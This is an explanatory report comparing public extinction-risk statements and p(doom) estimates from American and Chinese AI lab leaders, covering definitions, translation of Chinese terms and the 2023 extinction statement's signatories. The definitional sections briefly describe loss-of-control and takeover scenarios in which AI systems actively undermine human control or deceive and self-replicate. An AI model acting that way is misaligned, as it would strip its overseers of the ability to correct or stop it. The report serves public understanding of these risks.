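# Extinction-risk statements and probability estimates from Chinese and American AI lab leaders

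## What counts as an extinction-risk statement, and who counts as a lab leader

Several heads of American AI companies have said publicly that AI could end humanity, and some have estimated the probability. Heads of Chinese AI companies have said almost nothing similar, with a few exceptions, mainly Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Beijing company Z.ai.

The account above describes the situation in early December 2026, but it leaves open which statements and speakers should count. Three chief executives signed a one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023. Others have talked about people losing control of AI, or about the future going badly, which are different claims with different probabilities. Some of the starkest warnings have come from people who do not run a company. Unless researchers settle what to include first, a comparison of the two countries will mostly reflect how loosely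 they selected quotations for each.

### Extinction, existential catastrophe, loss of control

Extinction risk, the narrowest of the terms, is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. It would include a future in which eight billion people lived on in comfort under machines that nobody could ever overrule. A person can therefore consistently think that extinction is unlikely and existential catastrophe quite likely.

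Loss of control is an event that may or may not lead to either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science written for governments, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The severity varies by scenario, with extinction the most extreme outcome. Experts disagree about whether any of these scenarios is likely, and some consider them all implausible.

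Even careful definitions of loss of control differ in scope. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers both AI systems that undermine human control in pursuit of their own goals and people who passively cede control. The chapter on loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only systems that actively undermine control. It leaves the passive kind, where people rely on AI until they can no longer do without it, largely to a later discussion of human autonomy. The Singapore definition therefore groups an executive who worries that companies will hand over one decision after another with someone who fears a machine revolt.

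Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, went looking for an agreed definition and did not find one. (They work at Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems.) Some definitions require an AI more intelligent than humans and others only a sufficiently capable one. Some imply that control is gone for good, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not. So they took twelve concrete scenarios from the literature and placed each on two scales, one for severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and one for persistence (how hard it is to stop). From this they drew three degrees:

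- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, below the economic threshold that the US government uses for a national-level event.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is hard to contain, though still possible.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as when humanity dies out.

Twelve scenarios are not many, and the team warns that the boundaries are inexact. But the scenarios vary enough to show that "We could lose control of AI" is an extinction warning only if the speaker means the strict kind of loss of control, and speakers rarely say which kind they mean. They may not even mean that AI would take over. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control without AI gaining it, because enough disruption would cause that loss by itself.

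P(doom) is the informal name for a person's stated probability that AI ends in catastrophe. The earliest known use is in a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. Tyler, a sceptic, wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suspected that fear made good marketing. Forum users and AI researchers kept using the term, and newspapers picked it up in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4.

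"Doom" has no fixed meaning. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, gave separate probabilities for several outcomes to try to clear up confusion about his views. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that most humans die because of a takeover at 11%. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die from any cause within ten years of building powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity somehow irreversibly messes up its future in those ten years.

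Any of these could be taken as his p(doom), and the largest is about four times the smallest. None is strictly an extinction risk, because by "most humans" he meant more than half. The conditions attached to an estimate matter as much as the outcome it covers. Christiano put the chance that AI systems built by humans take over at 15%, but at about 50% if nobody made any effort to prevent it. He also asked readers to treat all his numbers as accurate to only half a significant figure, which is a reason for caution when comparing one executive's 10% with another's 20%.

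### Whose words count

For this comparison, a lab leader is anyone who, on the day of the statement, was a chief executive, chair, founder or chief scientist of a company that trains large AI models. The date matters because people change roles. On 5 August 2026, Google chief executive Sundar Pichai and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, who had run the lab until then, announced changes at Google DeepMind in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*, Hassabis gave up day-to-day operations and became chair, while Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the lab. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that the restructuring followed model delays and a string of high-profile departures.

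Hassabis therefore counts throughout, as chief executive before that date and as chair after it. Kavukcuoglu counts only from August 2026. He runs the lab, although his new title is senior vice president.

The American side of the comparison consists of these companies:

- OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.
- Google and Google DeepMind, which make Gemini. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google owns it, so its heads belong on the American side whatever their passports.
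- Meta, the owner of Facebook; xAI, which Elon Musk founded; and Microsoft.
- Nvidia, as a supplier. Its main business is the chips on which most of the others train their models, and its chief executive has a stake in how fast they build.

The Chinese side has more names, and readers outside China will know fewer of them:

- DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose cheap and capable R1 model startled American investors in January 2025.
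- Z.ai, which also goes by the name Zhipu. Besides Zhang Peng, its leaders include Tang Jie, founder and chief scientist.
- Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and MiniMax, based in Shanghai.
- Alibaba, the online retailer behind the Qwen models, and Baidu, the search company.
- Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, and ByteDance, which created TikTok.
- Huawei, which makes phones and network equipment. Like Nvidia it also sells AI chips, but it trains large models of its own and counts here for those.

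Staff researchers, academics and former executives are counted separately, mainly because of their power rather than their expertise. A staff researcher may well know more about the danger than the chief executive does. But a chief executive can delay a model, move money into safety work or commit the company to a limit, and has the attention of investors and regulators. A chief executive who says that the product might kill everyone therefore takes a risk, and could change what the company does. A staff researcher who says the same can argue inside the company or resign. Academics usually have no model to sell, and former executives can no longer delay a release.

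The rule excludes well-known voices on both sides. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer, left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI, but he never ran the company. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes Zhang Ya-Qin, who compared AI with nuclear technology and wondered whether humankind would have been better off not discovering uranium and radium. Zhang was once president of Baidu, but he was directing an AI institute at Tsinghua University when he made the comparison, so his remark is evidence about Chinese scientists. Counting it under Baidu would attribute to the company a warning that none of its sitting heads had made.

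### Four questions, and an invented sentence

Four facts are enough to classify a statement: the office the speaker held, the outcome they named, how strongly they put it, and the venue. A speaker may give the risk a number, call it a priority for society, describe it as a bare possibility, or deny it.

In an invented example, a woman on a conference panel says, "Once AI slips out of control, humanity may not get a second chance." Similar statements are common.

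This report first considers the office a speaker held when she made a statement. If she was chief executive of a company that trains large models, the statement goes into the record of lab leaders. If she had resigned a week earlier, it does not, even though her views presumably hadn't changed. This rule is a little arbitrary, but guessing when a person stops speaking for a company would be worse.

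She named loss of control as the outcome. "No second chance" hints at more, but the phrase fits both human extinction and a future in which everyone is alive but powerless. Her statement can be read at most as a warning of existential catastrophe, since she did not say that AI could kill all humans.

The sentence is also weaker than it sounds. "May" makes it only a possibility, which depends on AI first getting out of control, and she did not indicate how likely she thinks that is. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand or at one in two could sincerely say it. She did not ask governments or anyone else to treat the matter as a priority, whereas the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement did.

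The venue also matters. A panel answer is spontaneous, and few people outside the room may hear it. The same words in legislative testimony or a signed, published essay would show more deliberation and a greater willingness to have them quoted back at the speaker. For a Chinese executive, it also matters which language the speaker used and whether the audience was at home or abroad. Executives tend to give probabilities because an interviewer asked for one, so silence from an executive whom nobody has asked is not a refusal to answer.

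### What translation does to a warning

Now suppose that she runs a Chinese company and spoke in Chinese. Three terms cause most of the difficulty.

The most common term is 安全 (*anquan*), which means both safety and security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) explains the difference. In engineering, safety means preventing a system from harming the people and things around it through faults, bad design or foreseeable misuse, while security means protecting the system from attackers and other threats. Zhao's example is the British government's AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The new name reflected a shift in mission towards national security and crime, but this is lost in Chinese because both words are normally translated as 安全. Zhao wants engineers to use 安保 (*anbao*) for security, but concedes that the older usage is long established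 in laws and national standards.

When a Chinese chief executive says that the company takes AI 安全 seriously, an English translator has to choose between "AI safety", which will make many readers think of machines that escape human control, and "AI security", which will make them think of hackers. The speaker may have meant neither. Wasil and Durgin quote a Chinese technical standard on the 安全 of generative AI, under which providers should be cautious with models that can deceive humans, self-replicate or modify themselves. The same standard lists content that incites the subversion of state power among the main risks. A promise to take 安全 seriously could refer to either part, so on its own it is not evidence of concern about extinction.

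The usual Chinese translation of "existential risk" is 生存风险 (*shengcun fengxian*), literally "survival risk". 生存 can refer to the survival of a business as easily as that of a species, so an executive who talks about 生存风险 in a speech on competition may mean bankruptcy. The plain word for extinction is 灭绝 (*miejue*), and a translation that uses "extinction" where the original has no 灭绝 is worth checking.

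失控 (*shikong*) is the usual term for loss of control in Chinese official texts, but people also use it for a skidding car, a crowd or somebody's temper. The English phrase is ambiguous too, though less so. Stix and colleagues found "loss of control" used for a swerving car and for leaked personal data. A translator can write that AI might "get out of hand", which sounds like a nuisance, or that humanity might "lose control of AI", which sounds like a catastrophe.

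In Chinese, the invented sentence could be "人工智能一旦失控,人类可能就没有第二次机会了." A cautious translator might write "If AI ever got out of hand, people might not have another chance," and a bolder one "Once we lose control of AI, humanity may well never get a second chance." 一旦 (*yidan*) can mean either "if ever" or "once", so the English can leave open whether the loss of control will happen or partly assume that it will. 可能 (*keneng*) marks a possibility, so "may well" is stronger than the Chinese strictly supports. Neither translation mentions extinction because the Chinese sentence doesn't mention it.

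English quotations from Chinese executives rarely all come from the same translator. Wasil and Durgin used existing English translations where they found them, and Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated the other statements himself. This is sensible, but it means that two quotations can differ in force because different people translated them. A classification that depends on one word must therefore be based on the Chinese original.

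## The 2023 extinction statement and its signatories

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* with the names of several hundred people who agreed with it, three of whom ran leading AI companies. It reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The statement explicitly mentions extinction, while most remarks about losing control of AI don't specify the outcome.

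### Why one sentence

David Krueger, then an assistant professor of computer science at Cambridge, came up with the idea of a single-sentence statement. People who worried about AI disagreed about what would go wrong and what to do about it, so a longer letter would have forced them to resolve those disagreements before signing. Krueger told the Associated Press, in a report Cheddar published as *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts warn*, that he was "not wedded to some particular kind of risk". He added that an AI system would not need to be self-aware to threaten humanity.

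Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, gave reporters much the same explanation. He told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, that he did not want to push a menu of thirty possible interventions because that "dilutes the message". Meyer (2023) reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* that Hendrycks also worried that people might object to small details.

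In a short preamble to the statement, the Center wrote that experts, journalists and policymakers were already discussing many AI risks, but that people still found it hard to voice concern about the most severe ones. The Center wanted to make that easier and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures shared the concern. In game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A researcher who privately fears extinction but expects colleagues to laugh has good reason to keep quiet until she sees their names on a list. Krueger said that people used to mock him for his views. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed such concerns only in private.

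Roose also reported that the organisers first showed the statement to a few well-known experts, including Geoffrey Hinton. It then reached several of the major AI labs, where some employees signed. Roose counted more than 350 signatories at launch, while TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, counted more than 370. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers verified signatories by email or personal contact. The Center later accepted more signatures through a form on its website, also verified by email, so the list has grown since launch. These checks are good evidence that the signatures are genuine, but not of how signatories interpreted the statement.

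### The companies on the roll

The table covers the eight companies on the American side. It lists their chief executives and the founders and senior staff who signed.

| Company | Chief executive in 2023 | Founders and senior staff on the roll |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, signed | Ilya Sutskever (co-founder and chief scientist), John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba (co-founders), Mira Murati (chief technology officer) |
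| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, signed | Daniela Amodei (president and co-founder), Jared Kaplan, Chris Olah, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown (co-founders) |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis, signed | Shane Legg (co-founder), Lila Ibrahim (chief operating officer) |
| Google | Sundar Pichai, absent | James Manyika (senior vice president), Marian Croak, Jay Yagnik and Yossi Matias (vice presidents) |
| Microsoft | Satya Nadella, absent | Kevin Scott (chief technology officer), Eric Horvitz (chief scientific officer) |
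| xAI | Elon Musk, absent | Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu (co-founders) |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, absent | No founder or senior executive |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang, absent | No founder or senior executive |

Only three of the eight chief executives signed, so the common description of the statement as a warning of extinction from the heads of the American labs is too broad. Founders and chief scientists are lab leaders too, and including them brings the count to fourteen, from four of these companies. Microsoft's Horvitz would be a fifteenth if his title is close enough to chief scientist.

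Lab staff appear further down the list. More than two dozen people signed as OpenAI employees, including Jan Leike, who led a team working on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend). About sixty Google DeepMind employees signed, ranging from team leads to software engineers. The statement clearly had support inside these companies beyond the people who spoke to the press. It is harder to judge how much courage signing took, because a junior engineer takes little risk in agreeing with a chief executive who has already signed, and the list does not show who signed first.

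The chief executives of several smaller AI companies also signed, including Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection AI, who had founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Legg, and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, which makes image generators. The usual count of three chief executives is therefore correct only for what the Center for AI Safety called "top AI labs". Bill Gates, who co-founded Microsoft, is listed under his private office, Gates Ventures. He had left Microsoft's board in 2020 and is best treated as a former executive.

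The absences are harder to interpret than the signatures, though Meta comes closest to a clear case. The Center specifically told reporters that the company's leaders had not signed, and Yann LeCun, who then led Meta's AI research, is not on the later list of signatories. A Meta research scientist and a director of marketing science did sign.

Senior people at Google and Microsoft signed under their company titles, but the chief executives of both companies did not sign. Nadella was probably not surprised that his chief technology officer signed, but tolerating a colleague's signature is different from signing himself. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and another of its co-founders, also did not sign, and nobody takes this as a sign that OpenAI's leadership was divided.

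Musk's absence from the list is the oddest. He had been talking about the dangers of AI for years, so doubt about them was probably not the reason. On launch day, readers of *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics*, the announcement on an online forum for effective altruists, wondered why he had not signed. One guessed that the organisers had failed to reach him or that he had not found the time. Another thought it likely that they had not asked him because he was controversial. The organisers did not answer. Babuschkin and Wu appear on the list as co-founders of xAI, which Musk announced only in July 2023, so the Center must have added at least their titles after the launch.

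### The Chinese names

TechNode named three Chinese signatories at launch, all of them academics. Ya-Qin Zhang was dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Xianyuan Zhan was an assistant professor at the university. Zeng Yi was a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body. Zhang, the former Baidu president, has the closest ties to industry of the three, but he signed as a professor.

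The full roll has several more names from China, most of which seem to date from after the launch:

- Hongwei Qin, a research director at SenseTime, a company known for facial recognition that also trains large models.
- Hongyi Zhang, a research scientist at ByteDance.
- Alvin Wang Graylin, China president of HTC, a Taiwanese maker of phones and virtual-reality headsets.
- Brian Tse, chief executive of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.
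- Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute and Hengjin Cai of Wuhan University, both professors.

Only Qin and Hongyi Zhang worked for Chinese companies that train large models, and neither ran their company. The list does not give Hongyi Zhang's location, and ByteDance also employs researchers outside China. No head of DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, ByteDance or Huawei is on the list.

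Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) write in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that leading Chinese academics "and industry leaders" signed the statement. Leading academics did sign, but "industry leaders" is defensible only if read generously to include Graylin, or Ya-Qin Zhang on the basis of his former job. Readers who took the phrase to mean the heads of Chinese AI labs would be misled.

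It is not publicly known whether the Center approached any Chinese executive, so it would also be wrong to treat the missing names as refusals. The Center, an American nonprofit, wrote the one-sentence statement in English and sent it first to a few prominent experts, then to the labs. Roose's account of how it spread mentions no Chinese company. A reader of the forum announcement, thinking of Meta rather than China, asked whether some firms were missing because the organisers' network did not extend to them, but got no answer.

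The date matters too, because DeepSeek did not exist until July 2023 and Moonshot was only a few months old when the statement was launched. Baidu and Alibaba had each released a chatbot that spring, so the organisers could have considered them. But few people in San Francisco then thought of Chinese companies as leading labs, and the Center was trying to gather names that American newspapers would recognise.

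The website's form slightly weakens this excuse, because a Chinese chief executive could have signed later without an invitation. None did, but neither did Zuckerberg or Huang, and busy people seldom sign a statement after the news coverage has passed.

There is also some direct evidence that it matters who organises a statement. In March 2024, Zhang Peng of Z.ai and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, signed a statement from a Beijing meeting of Chinese and Western scientists, according to the signatory list of the *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. Two signatures are limited evidence, but they suggest that people in Chinese companies would sign a text on severe AI risks when Chinese scientists were among those asking.

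The 2023 list of signatories is strong evidence about the American lab leaders who signed, but a Chinese lab leader's absence from it is only weak evidence of their views. Singer and colleagues argue that the presence of prominent Chinese figures on the list and at the British government's AI summit that November helped make AI safety a legitimate policy topic in China, though one ranked below economic growth. *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, a summary of research by Concordia AI, likewise cites Chinese signatures on open letters as part of a wider change in 2023, when risks from the most advanced AI became a common subject of debate among Chinese experts. Both accounts describe a discussion led by experts rather than company heads.

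### What a signature commits a person to

An earlier letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asked for much more than the extinction statement. The Future of Life Institute, another American nonprofit, published it in March 2023. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all the key companies. If the companies could not arrange one quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. It also proposed new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI, and safety rules that outside experts would audit. It eventually drew 31,810 signatures.

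The pause letter was milder in one respect. It asked whether humanity should risk "loss of control of our civilization" and build minds that might replace people, but it did not use the word "extinction". The Center for AI Safety's statement, released two months later, named extinction but made a vaguer demand than the letter's call for a pause.

The pause letter and the extinction statement attracted different people. Musk signed the pause letter in the same month that he registered xAI, which he had not yet announced. Cheddar reported that leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not sign it and rejected a voluntary pause. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", but he presumably objected to the pause itself, since he later signed the extinction statement, which has no technical content. Zeng Yi signed both, according to *Promising Signals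 on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements compiled by MIRI, an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

Zeng also tried to find out what other people in China thought of the pause. For the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023), he and three colleagues collected 566 anonymous answers to an online questionnaire within a week of the letter's publicity:

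- 27% supported a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and another 6% wanted to pause all research on large models.
- 31% opposed a pause, and 30% thought that it would not work.
- 91% wanted mandatory rules on ethics, safety and governance for every large model used in services to society. Among researchers who worked on large models, the figure was 81%.

More than 24% of the AI researchers who responded to the questionnaire wanted the pause that the leaders of OpenAI and Google had turned down. Some respondents who favoured a pause wrote that they feared for human existence. The results of a quick online questionnaire are imprecise, and these do not identify any executives, but they are good evidence that some members of the Chinese technical community were worried about AI in the spring of 2023.

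Signatories of the 2023 extinction statement agreed only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside preventing pandemics and nuclear war. They did not agree to slow AI development or support any law. The statement gives no date for when AI might pose this risk, although Hendrycks told reporters that nobody was claiming GPT-4 or ChatGPT already did. The phrase "from AI" also leaves open whether the AI would act on its own or at the direction of a malicious person.

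Meyer suspected that this vagueness was a large part of the appeal for Altman and Amodei, since it left the companies free to do as they liked. The statement did not require its signatories to discuss policy, but the criticism is less fair to Altman, who was willing to do so. In the same month, he had told a Senate subcommittee that AI needed regulation and had proposed an international agency modelled on the one for nuclear energy. Some critics went further than Meyer and regarded such warnings as a way of advertising the product.

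Nobody could honestly sign the statement while believing that extinction from AI was impossible, or so unlikely that governments should ignore it. But "alongside" is weaker than many reports made it sound, because two problems can both be priorities even when one is much more likely than the other. The Center itself headed its press release with a claim that the risk was "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Roose wrote that AI should be considered a risk "on a par with" pandemics and nuclear wars.

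Even a small probability of extinction would be enough to justify signing the statement. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction from AI equals eight million expected deaths, somewhat more than the official worldwide toll of Covid-19. Most people would call a threat of that size a global priority, and someone who put the chance at one in two would be even more willing to sign. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could have held any estimate in that range when they signed.

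## The probabilities American lab leaders have given

Of the three chief executives who signed the 2023 extinction statement, only Dario Amodei of Anthropic has given a probability. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis have answered the question without giving a number. Elon Musk, the only other chief executive to give a probability, did not sign the statement and has given more estimates than anyone else. Three founders or chief scientists have also given numbers: Shane Legg of DeepMind, Benjamin Mann of Anthropic, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. No comparable figure from the head of a Chinese AI company is known.

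The table lists these answers by date, including those without a number. Several quotations come from collections by the campaign group ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. Both want limits on advanced AI, so they have reason to pick striking sentences, but they link to the originals.

| Date | Leader | Question | Answer | Time span | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Legg | Chance of human extinction from "badly done AI" | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Within a year of roughly human-level AI | Written interview on LessWrong |
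| July 2023 | Amodei | Is he an optimist or a pessimist about AI? | "Maybe 10% or 20%" that this "will go wrong" | None | Fortune Brainstorm Tech, Utah |
| September 2023 | Musk | Not reported | "Above zero" chance that AI kills everyone | None | Meeting with US senators |
| October 2023 | Amodei | Not reported | 10 to 25% that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | None | Interview |
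| February 2024 | Hassabis | His p(doom) | No number: above zero, and worth careful research | None | Podcast |
| April 2024 | LeCun | Not reported | Under 0.01% | None | Press report |
| October 2024 | Musk | Not reported | 10 to 20% "that it goes bad" | None | Future Investment Initiative, Riyadh |
| February 2025 | Musk | Not reported | "Only 20% chance of annihilation" | None | Interview |
| March 2025 | Musk | How real is the prospect of killer robots annihilating humanity? | 10 to 20% | Five to ten years | Senator Ted Cruz's podcast |
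| June 2025 | Pichai | His p(doom) | No number: the underlying risk is "pretty high" | None | Lex Fridman's podcast |
| July 2025 | Mann | His p(doom) | 0 to 10% | None | Lenny's Podcast |
| September 2025 | Amodei | His p(doom) | 25% that things go "really, really badly" | None | Axios AI+ DC Summit |
| October 2025 | Altman | His p(doom) | No number: "big enough to take seriously" | None | Podcast |
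| July 2026 | Musk | Has he changed his view that the chance is 10 to 20%? | No number: "It's not zero" | None | The Economist |
| December 2026 | Musk | What stage of civilisation has humanity reached? | No number: not zero | None | Tablet magazine |

### Amodei's 25%

Amodei's estimates have barely changed in two years, but they have been for different outcomes. At the Utah conference he sorted the dangers of AI into short, medium and long term, and put existential risk, where AI acts on its own and people struggle to stop it, at the extreme end of the long-term group. The journalist Jeremy Kahn then asked whether he was an optimist or a pessimist, as Oreskovic (2023) reported in *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*. Amodei guessed that things would go really well, with a 10 or 20% risk that "this" would go wrong. "This" could refer to AI as a whole, including people who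 use it to do harm with biology. Three months later he put the risk of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at up to 25%.

In September 2025 Jim VandeHei, who runs the news site Axios, asked Amodei on stage for his p(doom). Amodei said that he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". These add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for outcomes in between. Either he left those outcomes out to make his answer more quotable, or "really, really badly" includes milder outcomes than the phrase suggests.

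Journalists filled the gap in different ways:

- Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) explained p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity.
- TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* made the outcome a society-ending disaster.
- Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* attached the figure to job losses and security risks.
- Royle (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*, took "the future" to mean "our existence".

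Amodei's sentence does not make clear which of these readings he meant, and they range from unemployment to the death of everyone. In January 2026 he said the world was considerably closer to real danger than in 2023, but he gave no new probability. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* was still quoting his 2025 figure in September 2026.

### Musk, from "above zero" to "not zero"

Musk has named clearer outcomes than Amodei, though not consistently. In the Riyadh interview, reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), he said vaguely that AI might "go bad", but four months later he spoke of annihilation.

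Musk's answer to Senator Cruz is the only one in the table with a number, a definite outcome and a period in calendar years, but the published versions differ. ControlAI quotes him as saying "20% likely, maybe 10%", within "5 to 10 years". The Singju Post's transcript has "Likely, maybe 10%" and ten years. ControlAI's version is probably closer to what he said, because "Likely, maybe 10%" seems to be missing a word. Musk also went on to call the glass 80 to 90% full, which fits a risk of 10 to 20%.

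By 2026 Musk had stopped giving a figure. In July Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, reminded him of his earlier estimate of 10 to 20% and asked whether he had changed his mind. According to the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he replied that the risk was "not zero" and that he had decided to look on the bright side. When she asked again whether the 10 to 20% still held, he talked about the heat death of the universe. Fong, in *Musk highlights existential threat amid headlong race for AI*, and the summary published with the transcript both presented the figure as Musk's latest assessment, although only Minton Beddoes gave it in the exchange.

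He was no more specific in an interview with the American magazine Tablet on 1 December 2026. Sina's *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零* (2026) put the chance of runaway AI destroying humanity at "not zero" in its headline. Vedomosti's *Маск* (2026) reported that he listed AI, natural disaster and world war as things that could bring humanity close to extinction. The most recent percentage from either chief executive therefore seems to be Amodei's from September 2025.

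### The other answers

Sundar Pichai of Google came close to giving a number when he told Fridman that the underlying risk was "actually pretty high". He said he was still optimistic about p(doom) because all of humanity would work together to reduce the danger if it became great enough. He was in effect distinguishing the risk before people respond from the risk afterwards, and many people who give a single percentage do not say which they mean.

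Altman gave his highest estimate in the summer of 2015, some months before he co-founded OpenAI, when he said that AI would "probably, most likely" lead to the end of the world. Taken literally, that means more than 50%, but it sounds like a dark joke, since he went on to say that people would build great companies in the meantime.

LeCun's figure is by far the lowest. It accompanies his remark that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe people out, and somebody else may have turned that remark into a percentage. In September 2026, after he had left Meta to found AMI Labs, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quoted him as saying that any estimate was a wild guess, but that doom was much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

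Legg's row belongs in the table only on a generous reading. In 2011 DeepMind was a new London company that Google had not yet bought, and nobody was training large language models. His estimate still circulates beside his present title of chief AGI scientist, so it can look much newer than it is. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work about as well as people.)

Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, does not meet this report's definition of a lab leader, but she explained her reluctance to give a figure better than most. In August 2026 she told Royle that the chance of extinction was not zero and that anything beyond that was "just me guessing". There is no widely reported estimate from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft or Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

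### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The table's figures of 25% for Amodei and 20% for Musk don't show that Amodei is more worried than Musk was, because Musk was talking about annihilation and Amodei about things going badly. Amodei's figure would imply a 5% risk of extinction if one in five of his bad futures ended with everybody dead, and 25% if all of them did.

Musk's "p(doom)" is 20% or less if doom means extinction, but more than 50% if it includes a permanent loss of human control. He told Minton Beddoes that humans were unlikely to be in control in ten years, and compared them to chimpanzees beside a far more intelligent species. The comparison suggests that the loss of control would be permanent, in which case it meets the definition of an existential catastrophe. Musk plainly doesn't see it as a catastrophe, since in the same interview he called an age of abundance the most likely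 outcome.

In 2023 an interviewer asked Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, how likely she was to die from AI before 2100. She said about 20%, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that argues against building superintelligence. The question specifies an event and a deadline, but her answer isn't an estimate of extinction risk, because AI could kill her without killing everyone else.

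Most of the rows have no deadline at all. To see how much difference one makes, suppose for the sake of illustration that the risk is the same every year. The chance of getting through *n* years is then the chance of getting through one year, multiplied by itself *n* times. If *P* is the total probability of catastrophe and *r* the yearly risk:

(1 − *r*)^*n* = 1 − *P*, so *r* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*)

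For Amodei's 25%, *r* is about 2.8% a year if the risk is spread over ten years and 0.95% if it is spread over thirty. Musk's answer to Cruz did include a time span, but a loose one, so *r* ranges from about 1.05% a year (10% over ten years) to about 4.4% (20% over five years).

Evan Hubinger leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic but does not head the company. In September 2026, in a post that set off a public row, he put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, which is a yearly risk of at least about 1.05%. His figure sounds lower than the 25% given by his chief executive, Amodei, but if Amodei meant a period longer than about 27 years, Hubinger's yearly risk is higher. Amodei also did not specify extinction, as Hubinger did.

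The actual risk would change over time. Most people who worry about extinction from AI expect little danger until AI systems are much more capable than today's, and a great deal soon afterwards. The rows also differ in whether the speaker assumes that such systems will arrive.

If only very powerful AI could cause the catastrophe, its probability is the product of two others:

P(catastrophe) = P(very powerful AI arrives) × P(catastrophe, if it arrives)

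A total of 25% could come from someone who is certain that such AI will arrive and thinks it has a one-in-four chance of causing disaster, or from someone who thinks it has only a one-in-four chance of arriving but would then be certain to cause disaster. The first person might want to spend heavily on making the AI safe, while the second would want nobody to build it.

Legg is the only leader in the table who stated the second factor separately. His estimate of 5 to 50% applied to the year after something like human-level AI appears. In January 2025, he gave a 50% chance that AGI would arrive within three years. Multiplying the two gives a 2.5 to 25% chance that AGI arrives in that period and causes extinction within a year. This is only an illustration, because the two estimates are fourteen years apart and Legg may no longer hold the earlier one. Still, people could cite his numbers for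 a risk as high as 50% or as low as 2.5%.

Splitting the estimate this way also implies that it should rise as very powerful AI becomes more likely to arrive soon. If a leader thinks such AI would have a 25% chance of causing catastrophe, and the chance that it arrives soon rises from 40% to 80%, the total should double from 10% to 20%, even if the leader is no more pessimistic about the technology itself. AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, and both chief executives have said that far more powerful systems are close. Amodei has suggested 2026 or 2027, and Musk expects AI to exceed the combined intelligence of all humans by about 2030. Yet Amodei's 25% was already the top of his range in 2023, and Musk has gone back to "not zero".

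They may have assumed all along that such AI was coming, or they may now think it will be safer than they once feared. It is also quite possible that neither ever worked the number out this way.

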